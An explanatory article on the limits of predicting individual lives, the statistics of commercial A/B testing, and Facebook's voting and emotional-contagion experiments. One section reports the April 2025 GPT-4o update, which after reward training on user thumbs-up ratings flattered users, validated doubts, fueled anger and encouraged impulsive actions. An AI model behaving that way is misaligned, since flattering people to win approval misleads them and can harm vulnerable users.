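| Child | Actual GPA | Squared error of guessing 3.0 | Model's prediction | Squared error of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.00 | 2.9 | 0.81 |
| B | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.9 | 0.16 |
| C | 3.5 | 0.25 | 3.1 | 0.16 |
| D | 4.0 | 1.00 | 3.1 | 0.81 |
| Total | | 2.50 | | 1.94 |

The model's R² is 1 − 1.94/2.50, or 0.22. It puts every child on the correct side of the average, but its prediction for child A is still off by 0.9 grade points instead of 1.0. Because the formula squares the errors, an R² of about 0.2 means the typical error is only about a tenth smaller than from guessing the average.

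The best scores in the Challenge were at about that level or far below it. Salganik and colleagues report an R² of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. Their benchmark was a simple regression with four variables chosen by an expert: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine. The best entries were only somewhat better than this benchmark, and many others did worse.

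The teams used different methods but made similar predictions. For every outcome, the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth, so combining entries hardly helped. All the teams predicted poorly for the same few children, mostly those with unusually high or low grades. They also made large errors for the families that went through an eviction or a layoff.

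### Accurate rates from weak individual predictions

A model with such a low score can still be accurate about groups. Suppose it correctly assigns a 16% risk of eviction to 2,000 families and a 3% risk to another 8,000. Its R² would be only 0.05. But if evictions are independent, we should expect 320 in the high-risk group and 240 in the other, and chance would typically move each number by only about 16 and the total of 560 by about 22, or 4%.

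The same model predicts little about any one family. In the high-risk group, 84% would avoid eviction, and 43% of all evictions would happen in the low-risk group. A city that offered help to the high-risk fifth would reach 57% of the families who would be evicted, which could make the model worth using. A landlord who turned away everyone in that group would be wrong about five families out of six. A recession could raise the risk in both groups, making even the group forecasts too low.

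### Explanations for the low scores

*Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) lists three explanations that researchers proposed: theories of child development were incomplete or wrong, the outcomes were inherently unpredictable, or a few thousand families were too few for machine learning. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) suggests that lives may be unpredictable over the six years between the last measurements and the outcomes.

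In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues went back to 40 of the families and interviewed 73 people. They chose many children whose grades had been much higher or lower than the best model predicted, and some whose grades had matched the prediction. The main interviewer in each case did not know the child's grades.

They divide the expected squared error into two parts. If Y is a child's outcome, X is everything the data record about the child, and f(X) is the prediction, then

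E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

The left term of the sum is the irreducible error, which exists because children with identical records can have different outcomes. No method can remove it without different data. The right term is the learning error, the gap between the prediction and the true average outcome for children with the same record.

The interviews revealed several sources of irreducible error, including events that happened after the last measurements. A girl the researchers call Bella had a stable childhood, but then her father died, her mother became depressed and her grades fell. The model predicted a GPA of 3.15 for Charles, who reported 1.75. He attended an online school and, in the term those grades covered, had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he often played video games. His mother put a stop to this, and his grades recovered.

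In other cases, the survey had missed something or measured it crudely. Lola's GPA was 3.75, against a prediction of 3.04. Her mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was small, but an elderly neighbor got Lola ready for school every morning, which the survey had no variable for. At age nine, Hennessey chose the lowest answer available, "not very close," to describe her relationship with her mother, who sometimes threw her out of the house. Hennessey's GPA was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71.

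Learning error comes from having too few cases for the number of variables. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only pairs of them to interact, researchers would have to estimate 500,500 parameters from about 2,000 families. Adding cases reduces the learning error but does not change the irreducible error. Researchers can reduce that by adding variables, but this makes learning harder.

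These stories make each explanation plausible but don't show how much of the error it accounts for. Anyone looking back can find a reason for a surprising grade, and some children keep their grades up after losing a father. The interviewers also found no small set of extra questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions.

### More outcomes for the same families

To check whether the Challenge's six outcomes were unusually difficult to predict, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, predicted 484 outcomes at age 15 from the same study, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than the training average. The median gain over a regression with one variable was 0.01.

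A few outcomes were far more predictable. R² was 0.63 for whether the caregiver was married to the child's other biological parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. These predictions covered the same families and the same six years as the others, so the small sample and the time gap don't rule out good predictions when an outcome changes slowly or follows a regular path. Height didn't need a complicated model, since a regression on the child's sex and height percentile at age nine also reached an R² of 0.62.

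Scores that combined several survey questions were somewhat easier to predict than single answers, with a median R² of 0.06 compared with 0.02. Cantrell and colleagues had expected this, because random variation in the separate answers partly cancels out, as individual luck does in a national total.

### Predicting deaths in Denmark

Government registers cover far more people than any survey. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2024), Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues used Danish records of jobs, income, addresses and hospital visits from 2008 to 2015. They wrote each life as a sequence of events, like words in a sentence, and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Their model, life2vec, estimated which people aged 35 to 65 would die in the next four years. They concluded that accurate individual predictions are possible.

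Their main score is the correlation between the yes-or-no predictions and what happened, corrected for people whose fate was unknown. According to the supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, it was 0.41 for life2vec, 0.37 for an older type of neural network and 0.06 for a life table. The life table, the insurer's basic tool, is therefore almost useless for picking out who will die, although insurers can use it to price thousands of policies well.

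Squaring the correlation gives a rough comparison with the Challenge. The yes-or-no predictions explain about 17% of the variation in who died, which is much better than the Challenge's results for evictions and layoffs but no better than its results for grades. The model also had a balanced accuracy of 79%, which is the average of its success rates among people who died and people who survived. Together, the published scores imply that about 8% of the test sample died and that the model flagged about 70% of the people who died, but that only about a third of the people it flagged died. If 2% of a population died, a model with the same success rates would flag about nine people for each one who died.

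More kinds of data did help, since the correlation was only 0.32 without the health records. But the model was better at predicting deaths in the near future than later ones. Of five deaths it had rated very unlikely, two were accidents, two were cancers and one was a heart attack. The correlation for emigration was only 0.17.

### A language model trained on German lives

In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) took a language model that already contained general knowledge about jobs, schooling and illness and trained it further on the histories of about 65,000 Germans. Given a person's history up to some point, the model predicted the type of the next recorded event correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best standard method. It was much better at timing, getting both the event and the person's age right in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0%.

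It therefore got the event or its timing wrong nearly two times out of three, but the ages at which its simulated people married, had children and died closely followed the real distributions. Other language models also seem to be better at groups than at individuals. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) finds that six of them understate how much life satisfaction varies between people but largely preserve its pattern across social groups.

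### Predicting births in the Netherlands

The best evidence on the limits of prediction comes from a Dutch contest. In *Births are difficult to predict*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked 147 researchers to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used a detailed survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people, and others used registers covering nearly six million. The F1 score combines the share of new parents a model identifies with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

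| Data and model | New parents identified | Positive predictions that were correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best register model | 64% | 55% | 0.59 |
| Best survey model | 66% | 91% | 0.76 |

The scores aren't directly comparable, because a larger share of the survey sample had children. After Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the survey model scored 0.63, only slightly ahead. The registers had no clear advantage despite their size. A transformer and a fine-tuned language model both scored 0.57, just below the best register model, which used decision trees.

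Even the better individual predictions gave poor totals. The survey model predicted about 27% fewer new parents than there were, and the register model predicted about 16% more. The birth rate in the training data would have given a much closer total, because the organizers had divided the sample into similar parts. Adding up well-estimated probabilities is a better way to forecast a total than counting yes-or-no predictions.

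Sivak and colleagues also estimated how well any model could predict births. They simulated people whose age, partnership and wish for a child were known, and left only conception, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure to chance. A model given those three facts scored between 0.86 and 0.96, depending mainly on how many births came from failed contraception. The real limit is probably lower, because the simulated people never changed their minds or separated.

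### Whether the limit lies in data or in lives

The best predictions of the Challenge outcomes have hardly improved since 2017. Cantrell and colleagues did about as well as that year's winning teams on the outcomes that both predicted. They did not try some newer methods, such as models pretrained on many other data tables, so improvement is still possible. Some of the Danish and Dutch results are higher, but they concern different outcomes and shorter periods.

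Small sample size now looks like a minor part of the explanation, at least for births. When Sivak and colleagues cut the register model's training data from about four million people to the size of the survey, its F1 fell only from 0.59 to 0.50, and training on more than 100,000 people brought little gain. Asking the right question mattered more, since a model that used only people's answers about whether and when they intended to have children scored 0.64, higher than any register model.

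The low scores are therefore partly due to inadequate data, and better measurements could raise them. But some of what happens in people's lives is unpredictable. Even perfect knowledge of a couple's plans would not reveal the month of conception. Researchers can estimate the monthly chance of conceiving, but they have no such estimate for events like a boy moving his schoolwork to the basement, and nobody knows how much this kind of unpredictability limits predictions of grades and evictions.

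## Commercial A/B testing: finding what moves the average user

Internet companies can increase their sales by comparing versions of a page in randomized experiments, or A/B tests, and keeping the one with the better average result. This doesn't require the individual predictions that the Fragile Families teams found so hard to make.

In 2012 an employee of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, suggested adding the first line of an ad's text to its headline. Nobody thought the idea important, so it went untried for more than six months, as Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) recount in *Introduction and Motivation*. Then a developer saw how easy it would be to program and tested it on real users. Within hours, the test set off an automatic alert for suspiciously high revenue. These alerts usually indicate a bug, such as billing advertisers twice, but this time the gain was real. The change was the best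 revenue idea in Bing's history, raising revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone.

### One test, from assignment to launch

Most online tests assign each user, rather than each page view, to a group. Software scrambles the user's identification number into an effectively random one, which determines whether the user is in group A, with the current version, or group B, with the new one. The same identification number always gives the same result, so returning users keep seeing the same version. Each test scrambles the numbers differently, so a user's group in one test is unrelated to their group in another, and many tests can share the same users.

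The software then records what people do. If each group has n users and the outcome has a standard deviation of σ across users, the difference between the two group averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n), which is how far chance typically moves the difference. Companies usually call a result statistically significant if the difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A change with no effect would pass that threshold in 5% of tests, half of them in the favorable direction.

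Suppose the experimenters want an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size δ. The measured difference will fall on either side of δ by chance. For it to exceed 1.96 standard errors four times out of five, δ has to be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.8 in all. Setting δ equal to 2.8σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives the rule that Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) use in *Power Analysis is Essential*:

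n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Suppose 5% of an online shop's visitors buy something, and a new design might raise that to 5.05%. The variance, p(1 − p), is 0.0475, and the difference to detect, δ, is 0.0005. The shop needs 16 × 0.0475/0.0005², or about 3.04 million users in each group. If the design has that effect, the shop should expect 152,000 buyers in group A and 153,520 in group B. Chance typically moves the gap between them by about 540, so a true gap of 1,520 will usually be detectable.

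| Purchase rate rises from 5% to | Relative gain | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 10% | 30,400 |
| 5.25% | 5% | 121,600 |
| 5.05% | 1% | 3,040,000 |
| 5.005% | 0.1% | 304,000,000 |

Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many users. Kohavi and colleagues report that gains are typically under 1% and rarely over 2% or 3%, so even the largest companies run short of users. In *A/B Testing* (2018), Azevedo, Deng and colleagues quote a complaint that Google wanted more traffic than its ten billion searches a month.

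Before launching version B, the team also checks guardrail measures, such as crashes or visits per user, which it is unwilling to make worse. Bing could raise revenue for a while by covering the page with ads. The longer headlines were acceptable because the measures of user experience did not get significantly worse.

The number of users in each group is also a guardrail. Kohavi and colleagues criticize a study that planned to show rounded and sharp-angled ads equally often, but showed the rounded ads 65,495 times and the sharp-angled ones 83,331 times. Chance would typically move each count about 190 from an even split. The advertising platform had been choosing viewers likely to click, so the two audiences were not comparable.

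### Using what people did before the test

Much of the variation in a test comes from differences that existed before it started. Some people buy something every week and others hardly ever do, and a random split may put slightly more of the frequent buyers in one group. Companies correct for this with a method called CUPED, short for "controlled-experiment using pre-experiment data", which Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) examine in *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing*. It replaces each group's average outcome Ȳ with

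Ȳ − θ(X̄ − X̄_all)

Here X̄ is the group's average on an earlier measure, such as purchases in the month before the test, and X̄_all is the average of that measure over both groups. θ is the expected difference in the outcome for each unit of difference in the earlier measure. Suppose θ is 0.5, and people in group B bought an average of 2.02 items in the month before the test, compared with 2.00 for both groups combined. CUPED then lowers group B's result by 0.01. The new version can't have caused a difference that existed before anyone saw it, so the correction removes some of the chance variation without biasing the estimated effect.

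With the best choice of θ, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between the earlier measure and the outcome. A correlation of 0.7 would reduce the number of users the shop needs in each group from 3.04 million to 1.55 million, while a correlation of 0.3 would reduce it only to 2.77 million. The method doesn't help with new users, because they have no history.

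Some versions of CUPED can make estimates less precise. At ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, a common version that uses one θ for the whole sample more than tripled the standard error in about 0.1% of tests. Zhang and colleagues recommend calculating θ separately for each group.

The earlier measure can also be an AI model's prediction of what each person will do. Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, tried this on survey experiments, an email marketing test and a test on a large technology platform. They call the gains "real if modest", and found them larger in studies with a lot of text or other unstructured data. Useless predictions do little harm, because θ then shrinks toward zero. The method still measures the responses of real people, unlike proposals to replace them with simulated ones.

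### What large testing programs have found

Thirteen organizations that met in 2018 had together tested more than 100,000 changes in the previous year. Six years later, Microsoft alone was running 100,000 tests a year, according to Kohavi and colleagues. Hosseini (2026) writes in *Multi-Experiment Analysis* that some organizations run tens of thousands of tests at once.

Most ideas tested in commercial experiments fail to improve the measure they target. Kohavi, Tang and Xu report that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft succeeded. At Bing and Google, where years of testing had already used up many of the easy gains, the figure was about 10% to 20% for some measures. The median success rate across several organizations with large programs is 10%. Expensive ideas can fail too, as when Bing spent more than $25 million over about two years adding results from Facebook and Twitter,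 with no significant effect on its key measures.

Experienced people are also bad at recognizing good ideas. At Amazon, a senior vice-president opposed recommending products based on what was already in a customer's shopping cart, because it might distract people from paying. The company forbade the engineer Greg Linden to continue working on the feature, but he tested it anyway. It won by such a wide margin that Amazon hurried to launch it.

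When few ideas work, a larger share of the apparent successes are false. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 ideas help and the other 900 do nothing. If tests have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, they will find about 80 of the good ideas. About 2.5% of the useless ideas, or 22, will show a significant gain by chance, so about 22% of the 102 apparent successes are false.

Small tests are much less reliable. The article with the uneven ad counts also included a properly randomized test of 919 visits, in which rounding the corners of a website's buttons and other elements raised clicks by 55%. By the formula above, detecting a 2% gain would have taken about 516,000 users per version. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three websites, each with over two thousand times as many users as the original test had visits. The gains from rounded buttons were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none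 of them statistically significant. If the true effect is that small, a test of 919 visits can produce a significant result only if it greatly overestimates the effect.

Bing guards against this by retesting the final version of each successful idea. Its relevance team of several hundred people aims to improve one overall measure by 2% a year, and only the gain in the second test counts toward that goal. Without such a rule, employees have a reason to test many weak ideas and take credit for the lucky ones. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) studies how companies should pay people whose rewards depend on noisy results like these.

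### A few very large gains

Azevedo and colleagues studied 1,466 tests at Bing. The tests averaged 19 million users and lasted about 11 days. They mainly looked at the success rate, the share of searches in which users seemed to find what they wanted. The average change was 0.001%. The middle half of the results spanned 0.036%, about what chance would produce if none of the ideas had any effect.

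The largest gain in the 1,466 Bing results was 1.525%, which is 24 standard deviations above the average, and this one test accounts for about 40% of the variance in the whole set. Lexis's dispersion ratio for the set is about 2, meaning that the results varied twice as much as chance predicts. Bing therefore learned almost nothing from an ordinary test except that the change had no large effect, but a rare test could be worth a great deal. Practitioners valued a 1% improvement in the success rate at hundreds of millions of dollars.

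Azevedo and colleagues describe such extremes with a power law, in which the chance of an effect larger than s is proportional to s^(−α). A rough estimate from the 30 largest results puts α at 1.3. Effects ten times as large are then only about 20 times as rare, so in total they add up to about half as much as the smaller ones. If α were 4, they would be 10,000 times as rare and add up to a thousandth as much. In a later version of the study, quoted in *The inequality of A/B testing*, the best 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of past gains.

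If α is below 3, the model favors testing every available idea, even if each test has to be smaller. Detecting a 12% gain in the online shop's purchase rate would take about 21,000 users per group instead of three million. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) also evaluates a testing program by its total gains, not by whether each result is significant.

This advice has a different aim from the case for large tests that Kohavi and colleagues make, though the two seem to conflict. Small tests are useful for finding huge gains but measure modest ones poorly. The case for small tests also depends heavily on a few extreme results, which engineering errors can also produce. Azevedo and colleagues removed every test with signs of such errors, and they warn against applying their findings to newer products or to other fields, such as anti-poverty programs.

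### A search that needs no theory of the user

A company that keeps testing changes and launching the winners is searching through possible versions of its product. It needs changes to test, enough users and a measure of success, but it doesn't need to know why people prefer one version to another. Google once tested 41 shades of blue on its results pages, which frustrated its lead visual designer. The color changes it eventually made substantially increased user engagement.

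Small gains can add up even when most tests fail. Kohavi and colleagues report that 250 tests of Airbnb's search ranking over a year and a half raised bookings per visitor by a total of 6%. The average successful test added 0.3%, which implies that only about 20 of the 250 succeeded.

An A/B test can show that a change works without showing why, so a company may not know which part of the change it needs to keep. Kohavi gives a medical example in *Lessons from Running A/B/n Tests for 12 years*. In the eighteenth century, the naval surgeon James Lind found in an experiment that citrus fruit cured scurvy, but he didn't know why. He later used lemon juice concentrated by heating, which destroyed the vitamin C.

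A search by small steps can also get stuck at a design that no small change improves, even though a very different design would be better. Kohavi, Tang and Xu recommend trying a few radical ideas as well, but warn that most big redesigns fail.

AI can speed up parts of this process. Arbour and colleagues cite work that uses language models to improve persuasive messages and to sort participants into similar groups before random assignment. If a model can write a thousand versions of a message for almost nothing, the number of users limits how fast the search can go, rather than the supply of ideas.

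### Where the tests mislead

Most tests last a week or two, which may be too short to reveal the lasting effect. Some users click on a new feature just because it is new. If it raises clicks by 3% in the first week, 1.5% in the second and nothing after that, a two-week test will show an average gain of 2.25%, but the gain over the year is only 0.09%. Short tests also commonly make a better design look worse than it is, because people who are used to the old one may struggle with the new one at first.

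Running a test for longer helps with both problems, but many long-run effects are still too small to detect. Bing's engineers considered two measures of long-term use more important than the success rate. For one of them, the results of the 1,466 tests had a standard deviation of 0.158%, the same as the average standard error. Chance could therefore explain nearly all the variation, and most launch decisions were based on short-run measures.

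Spillovers, in which the treatment of one group affects the other, are another source of error. Suppose a taxi app has 1,000 free cars and gives half its customers a discount. If the discounted group books 550 cars and leaves 450 for the rest, the test shows a 22% gain. Giving everyone the discount would add no rides, because there are only 1,000 cars. Social networks have a similar problem when a message that one person receives influences their friends. Companies can reduce the error by assigning whole regions or countries instead of individuals, as Google did in some tests of its advertising system, but this leaves far fewer units to compare.

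Tests that run at the same time can also interfere with each other. Hosseini describes two notification tests in which the first changed who took part in the second. The second test never reached 96% of the people who had the old version in the first, compared with 79% of those who had the new version. Recent studies suggest that most interactions between tests are small, so companies usually analyze each test separately.

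The most serious problem is often the choice of measure. A company wants customers to stay for years, but in a two-week test it can count only clicks, visits and purchases. Clicks are a proxy metric, and a misleading headline can raise them while making people trust the site less. The more changes a company tests against a proxy, the more likely it is to find one that raises the proxy without helping the customer, which is a form of Goodhart's law.

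### Surrogate indices and holdout groups

Companies try to forecast long-run effects by combining several short-run measures into a surrogate index. They use past data to estimate h(S), the average long-run outcome of people with short-run results S. They then calculate h(S) for everyone in the new test and take the difference between the group averages as the predicted long-run effect.

Suppose that in a subscription service's past data, the renewal rate was two percentage points higher for each extra day of use in the first two weeks and five points lower for each complaint. A new version adds an average of 0.1 days of use and 0.02 complaints per person. The index predicts that the renewal rate will rise by 0.1 × 2 − 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 percentage points, so the company doesn't have to wait a year to estimate the effect.

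The prediction is correct only if the new version affects renewals entirely through the measures in the index, and if the past relationship still holds and is causal. The last condition can easily fail. Users of Microsoft's Office 365 who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel, because heavy users see more errors and also tend to stay. An index built carelessly from those data would predict that more crashes increase renewals. Similarly, if the subscription service raised daily use by sending constant reminders, the extra days might not be as valuable as days people chose themselves.

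A long-term holdout group is slower but needs fewer assumptions. The company keeps a random sample of its users on the old version for months after everyone else has received the new one, then compares the two groups. Kohavi describes a holdout of 10% of Bing's users, which Bing changed once a year.

Holdouts are better at measuring the combined effect of a year's changes than the effect of a single change. If the online shop had ten million regular users and held out a tenth of them, it could reliably detect a combined gain of about 1.3% or more, which is far more than most individual changes produce. The holdout is still a useful check, because adding up the gains from separate successful tests would overstate the total, since some of those results were lucky. But people in the holdout have to wait for real improvements, and engineers have to keep the old version working.

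### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, after a favorable A/B test, and withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admits that the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. One user complained on OpenAI's forum that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes even divine (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*).

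The cause was partly how OpenAI trained the model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them with several reward signals, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. Like A/B testing, this method needs no theory of why people prefer one response to another. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is often useful. But people sometimes give better ratings to responses that agree with them.

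OpenAI had also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, asked expert testers to talk with the model and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. Such tests use thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts said its behavior felt slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy. The company weighed the experts' impressions against the favorable numbers and decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

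The A/B test was badly suited to catching the problem because it measured user approval, which the training had just pushed the model toward winning. A larger test would only have measured that approval more precisely. OpenAI did not publish the size of the gains, so outsiders can't judge how strong the case for launching was.

Average approval can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose the update encouraged one user in 10,000 to make a dangerous decision. A test with 100,000 users would include about ten such people, and some of them might give the answer a thumbs-up. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the same rate would have affected 50,000 people.

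The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

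OpenAI promised to add evaluations for sycophancy and to block future launches over behavior problems even when the A/B results look good. It also said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better target than a thumbs-up, but it is still a proxy, since a user may stay satisfied for months after a chatbot flatters them into a bad decision.

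## Facebook's voting message and later experiments on social media feeds

Companies can also use A/B tests to measure behavior away from their own websites. On November 2, 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook tested whether a message at the top of its page would make people more likely to vote. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports the results for the roughly 61 million adults in the United States who visited the site that day.

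Facebook randomly chose 60,055,176 users to see a "social message". It encouraged them to vote, linked to a tool for finding polling places, and had an "I Voted" button with a count of the users who had clicked it. It also showed the faces of up to six friends who had already clicked the button. Another 611,044 users saw the message without the faces, and a control group of 613,096 saw no message.

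The faces raised the share of people who clicked "I Voted" from 17.96% to 20.04%. Because people may click the button to look good to their friends, the researchers also matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among those who saw the message with faces than in the control group, with a standard error of 0.17. The message without faces seemed to make no difference, although its standard error of 0.28 does not rule out a modest effect.

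The social message could plausibly have raised turnout by anywhere from 0.06 to 0.72 percentage points. This range is wide for such a large experiment because precision depends mostly on the smallest group, and only about 63,000 members of the control group would have had matching records. But turnout among people who saw the message without faces was also 0.39 points lower than in the social message group. If neither message had affected turnout, both small groups would have had to have lower turnout by chance.

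An increase of 0.39 percentage points among the matched users who saw the social message comes to about 24,000 votes. The records came from states with about 40% of the country's registered voters, so the researchers divided by 0.4 to get a national estimate of 60,000. Given the plausible range for the effect, the national total could be between about 9,000 and 110,000. The calculation assumes no effect on users whose records could not be matched, for example because they used a nickname, so the estimate may be too low.

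### Estimating the effect on friends

The comparison with the control group doesn't measure the message's indirect effect on users' friends. About 98% of a typical user's friends saw the social message, whichever group the user was in, so any votes those friends inspired would raise turnout about equally in all three groups and cancel out.

Bond and colleagues used the random assignment of each person's friends to estimate spillovers, the message's effects on friends of the people who saw it. Suppose that all ten of Ann's close friends saw the social message, but one of Ben's ten was randomly assigned to the control group. In a large enough sample, if people like Ann vote more often than people like Ben, the messages their friends saw are the likely cause.

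The researchers ranked friendships by how much the two people interacted on Facebook and counted the top fifth as close. The average user had about ten close friends. For each close friend who saw the social message, a person was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. Showing the message to a person's other Facebook friends had no detectable effect on that person's turnout.

One user can be a friend of many others, so the pairs are not independent, which makes it hard to tell how much of this could be chance. To check, the researchers kept the friendships and votes as they were, randomly reshuffled who had received which message, and repeated the calculation many times. In 95% of these reshuffles, the apparent effect was between −0.181 and +0.174 points. The actual estimate was slightly outside that range.

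The combined effect of all a person's close friends was an increase of about 1.8 points, or 282,000 votes nationally. Including the direct effect, the message would have produced 340,000 votes, equal to 0.14% of the voting-age population.

The spillover estimate makes up much of the total, but it is quite uncertain. If chance affects the real estimate about as much as it affects the reshuffled ones, the number of indirect votes could be anywhere from about 60,000 to 500,000. Bond and colleagues call their definition of a close friend arbitrary, and it covers exactly the two tenths of friendships in which the effect on turnout could be distinguished from chance. The estimate also implies that a message shown to one close friend has more than half the effect of seeing it yourself, which is surprisingly large, though possible if friends talk to each other about voting.

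Another technical problem is that the reshuffling assumes the message affects nobody, not even the people who see it. *Exact P-values for Network Interference* (2015) shows that when a treatment does affect its recipients, this method can find a significant spillover in up to 20% of experiments that have none, instead of the intended 5%. The proof uses an extreme example in which the treatment completely determines each recipient's outcome. Facebook's message explained almost none of the variation in who voted, so the error in that experiment was probably very small.

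David Choi (2014), in *Estimation of Monotone Treatment Effects in Network Experiments*, estimated the effect of showing friends' faces without modeling how people influence each other. He assumed only that the faces did not, on balance, reduce clicks among users who were not shown any. Under this assumption, he found with 95% confidence that the faces caused at least 1.2 million extra clicks on "I Voted". This is good evidence that the faces influenced what people did on Facebook, but it does not give a lower limit on the number of extra votes.

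### Experiments designed around friendships

Researchers can estimate the effect of sending everyone a message by assigning whole clusters of friends to the same version. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) tests this with a simulated network of 400 people, in which treating everyone instead of no one raises the average outcome by 58 units. Ignoring spillovers between people gave an average estimate of 35. Assigning clusters instead of individuals reduced the typical error of one estimation method from 54 units to 29.

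Meta, Facebook's parent company, uses software to group its users into clusters by looking for communities among them, according to *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026). The method works best when most friendships fall within clusters. But if all of them do, everyone gets the same treatment as their friends, and researchers can't separate the direct effect from the spillover. They may also lack data on important relationships, such as those between classmates who aren't connected online.

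### The 2012 repeat

Facebook repeated the voting experiment on the day of the 2012 presidential election. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, had reason to expect a smaller effect, because more people vote in presidential elections and campaigns try harder to reach the rest. This time Facebook separated the banner, which was like the 2010 message, from news feed stories about friends who had said they were voting. It assigned 96% of users to both, 1% to neither and 3% to just one.

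Among 15.1 million users matched to voting records, turnout was 74.08% for those assigned to both and 73.91% for those assigned to neither. The 0.17-point difference could have been due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.40). Only 150,139 people were assigned to neither, because Facebook wanted most users to have the same experience on election day. Splitting the matched users evenly would have reduced the standard error from about 0.11 points to 0.02.

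The researchers then adjusted for whether each person had voted in 2010, which removes chance variation in the same way as CUPED. The estimate rose to 0.24 points, with a range from 0.03 to 0.44. A phone notification had drawn some users to Facebook that day, which made the groups of visitors incomparable, so the estimate also includes people who never visited. Rescaling it to visitors alone gives about 0.35 points, close to the 2010 figure.

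| Estimate | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on turnout (percentage points) | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Effect per close friend | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Combined effect of close friends | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Direct votes | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Indirect votes | 280,000 | 180,000 |

The smaller effect still produced more direct votes because Facebook had more users. The spillover analysis also accounted for the messages each person had seen, which fixed the technical problem in the earlier study. Only the banner seemed to influence friends. Its effect on them was outside the range containing 99% of the reshuffled results, so the repeat experiment makes it considerably more likely that some spillover exists.

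The size of the effect through close friends is still uncertain. In the second experiment, their combined effect was less than a third of the 2010 figure, partly because the researchers counted only the top tenth of friendships, about five per person, as close. Neither experiment shows that the message changed an election result. Bond and colleagues point out that George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes in 2000, but extra turnout changes the winner only if the additional voters favor the trailing candidate by more than the margin.

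### Emotional contagion

In January 2012, Facebook tested whether the emotions in people's news feeds affected the emotions they expressed. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes the one-week experiment on 689,003 users. Facebook hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some posts containing negative words from another. Each of these posts had between a 10% and 90% chance of being hidden whenever the user loaded the feed, depending on the user's identification number. In the control groups, Facebook hid a similar share of posts at random.

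Software counted the emotional words in the participants' own posts. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. When they saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06.

These effects were tiny, ranging from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations. A fall of 0.1 percentage points is one fewer positive word per thousand, and the average participant wrote only about 180 words that week. Kramer and colleagues argued that even the smallest effect would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook. Hiding positive posts also reduced the total amount people wrote by about 3%.

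It is less clear that people's moods changed. Someone whose friends seem unhappy may hold back a cheerful remark out of tact. Kramer and colleagues argue that people weren't merely copying words, because hiding positive posts from them also led them to write more negative ones, but tact could explain that too.

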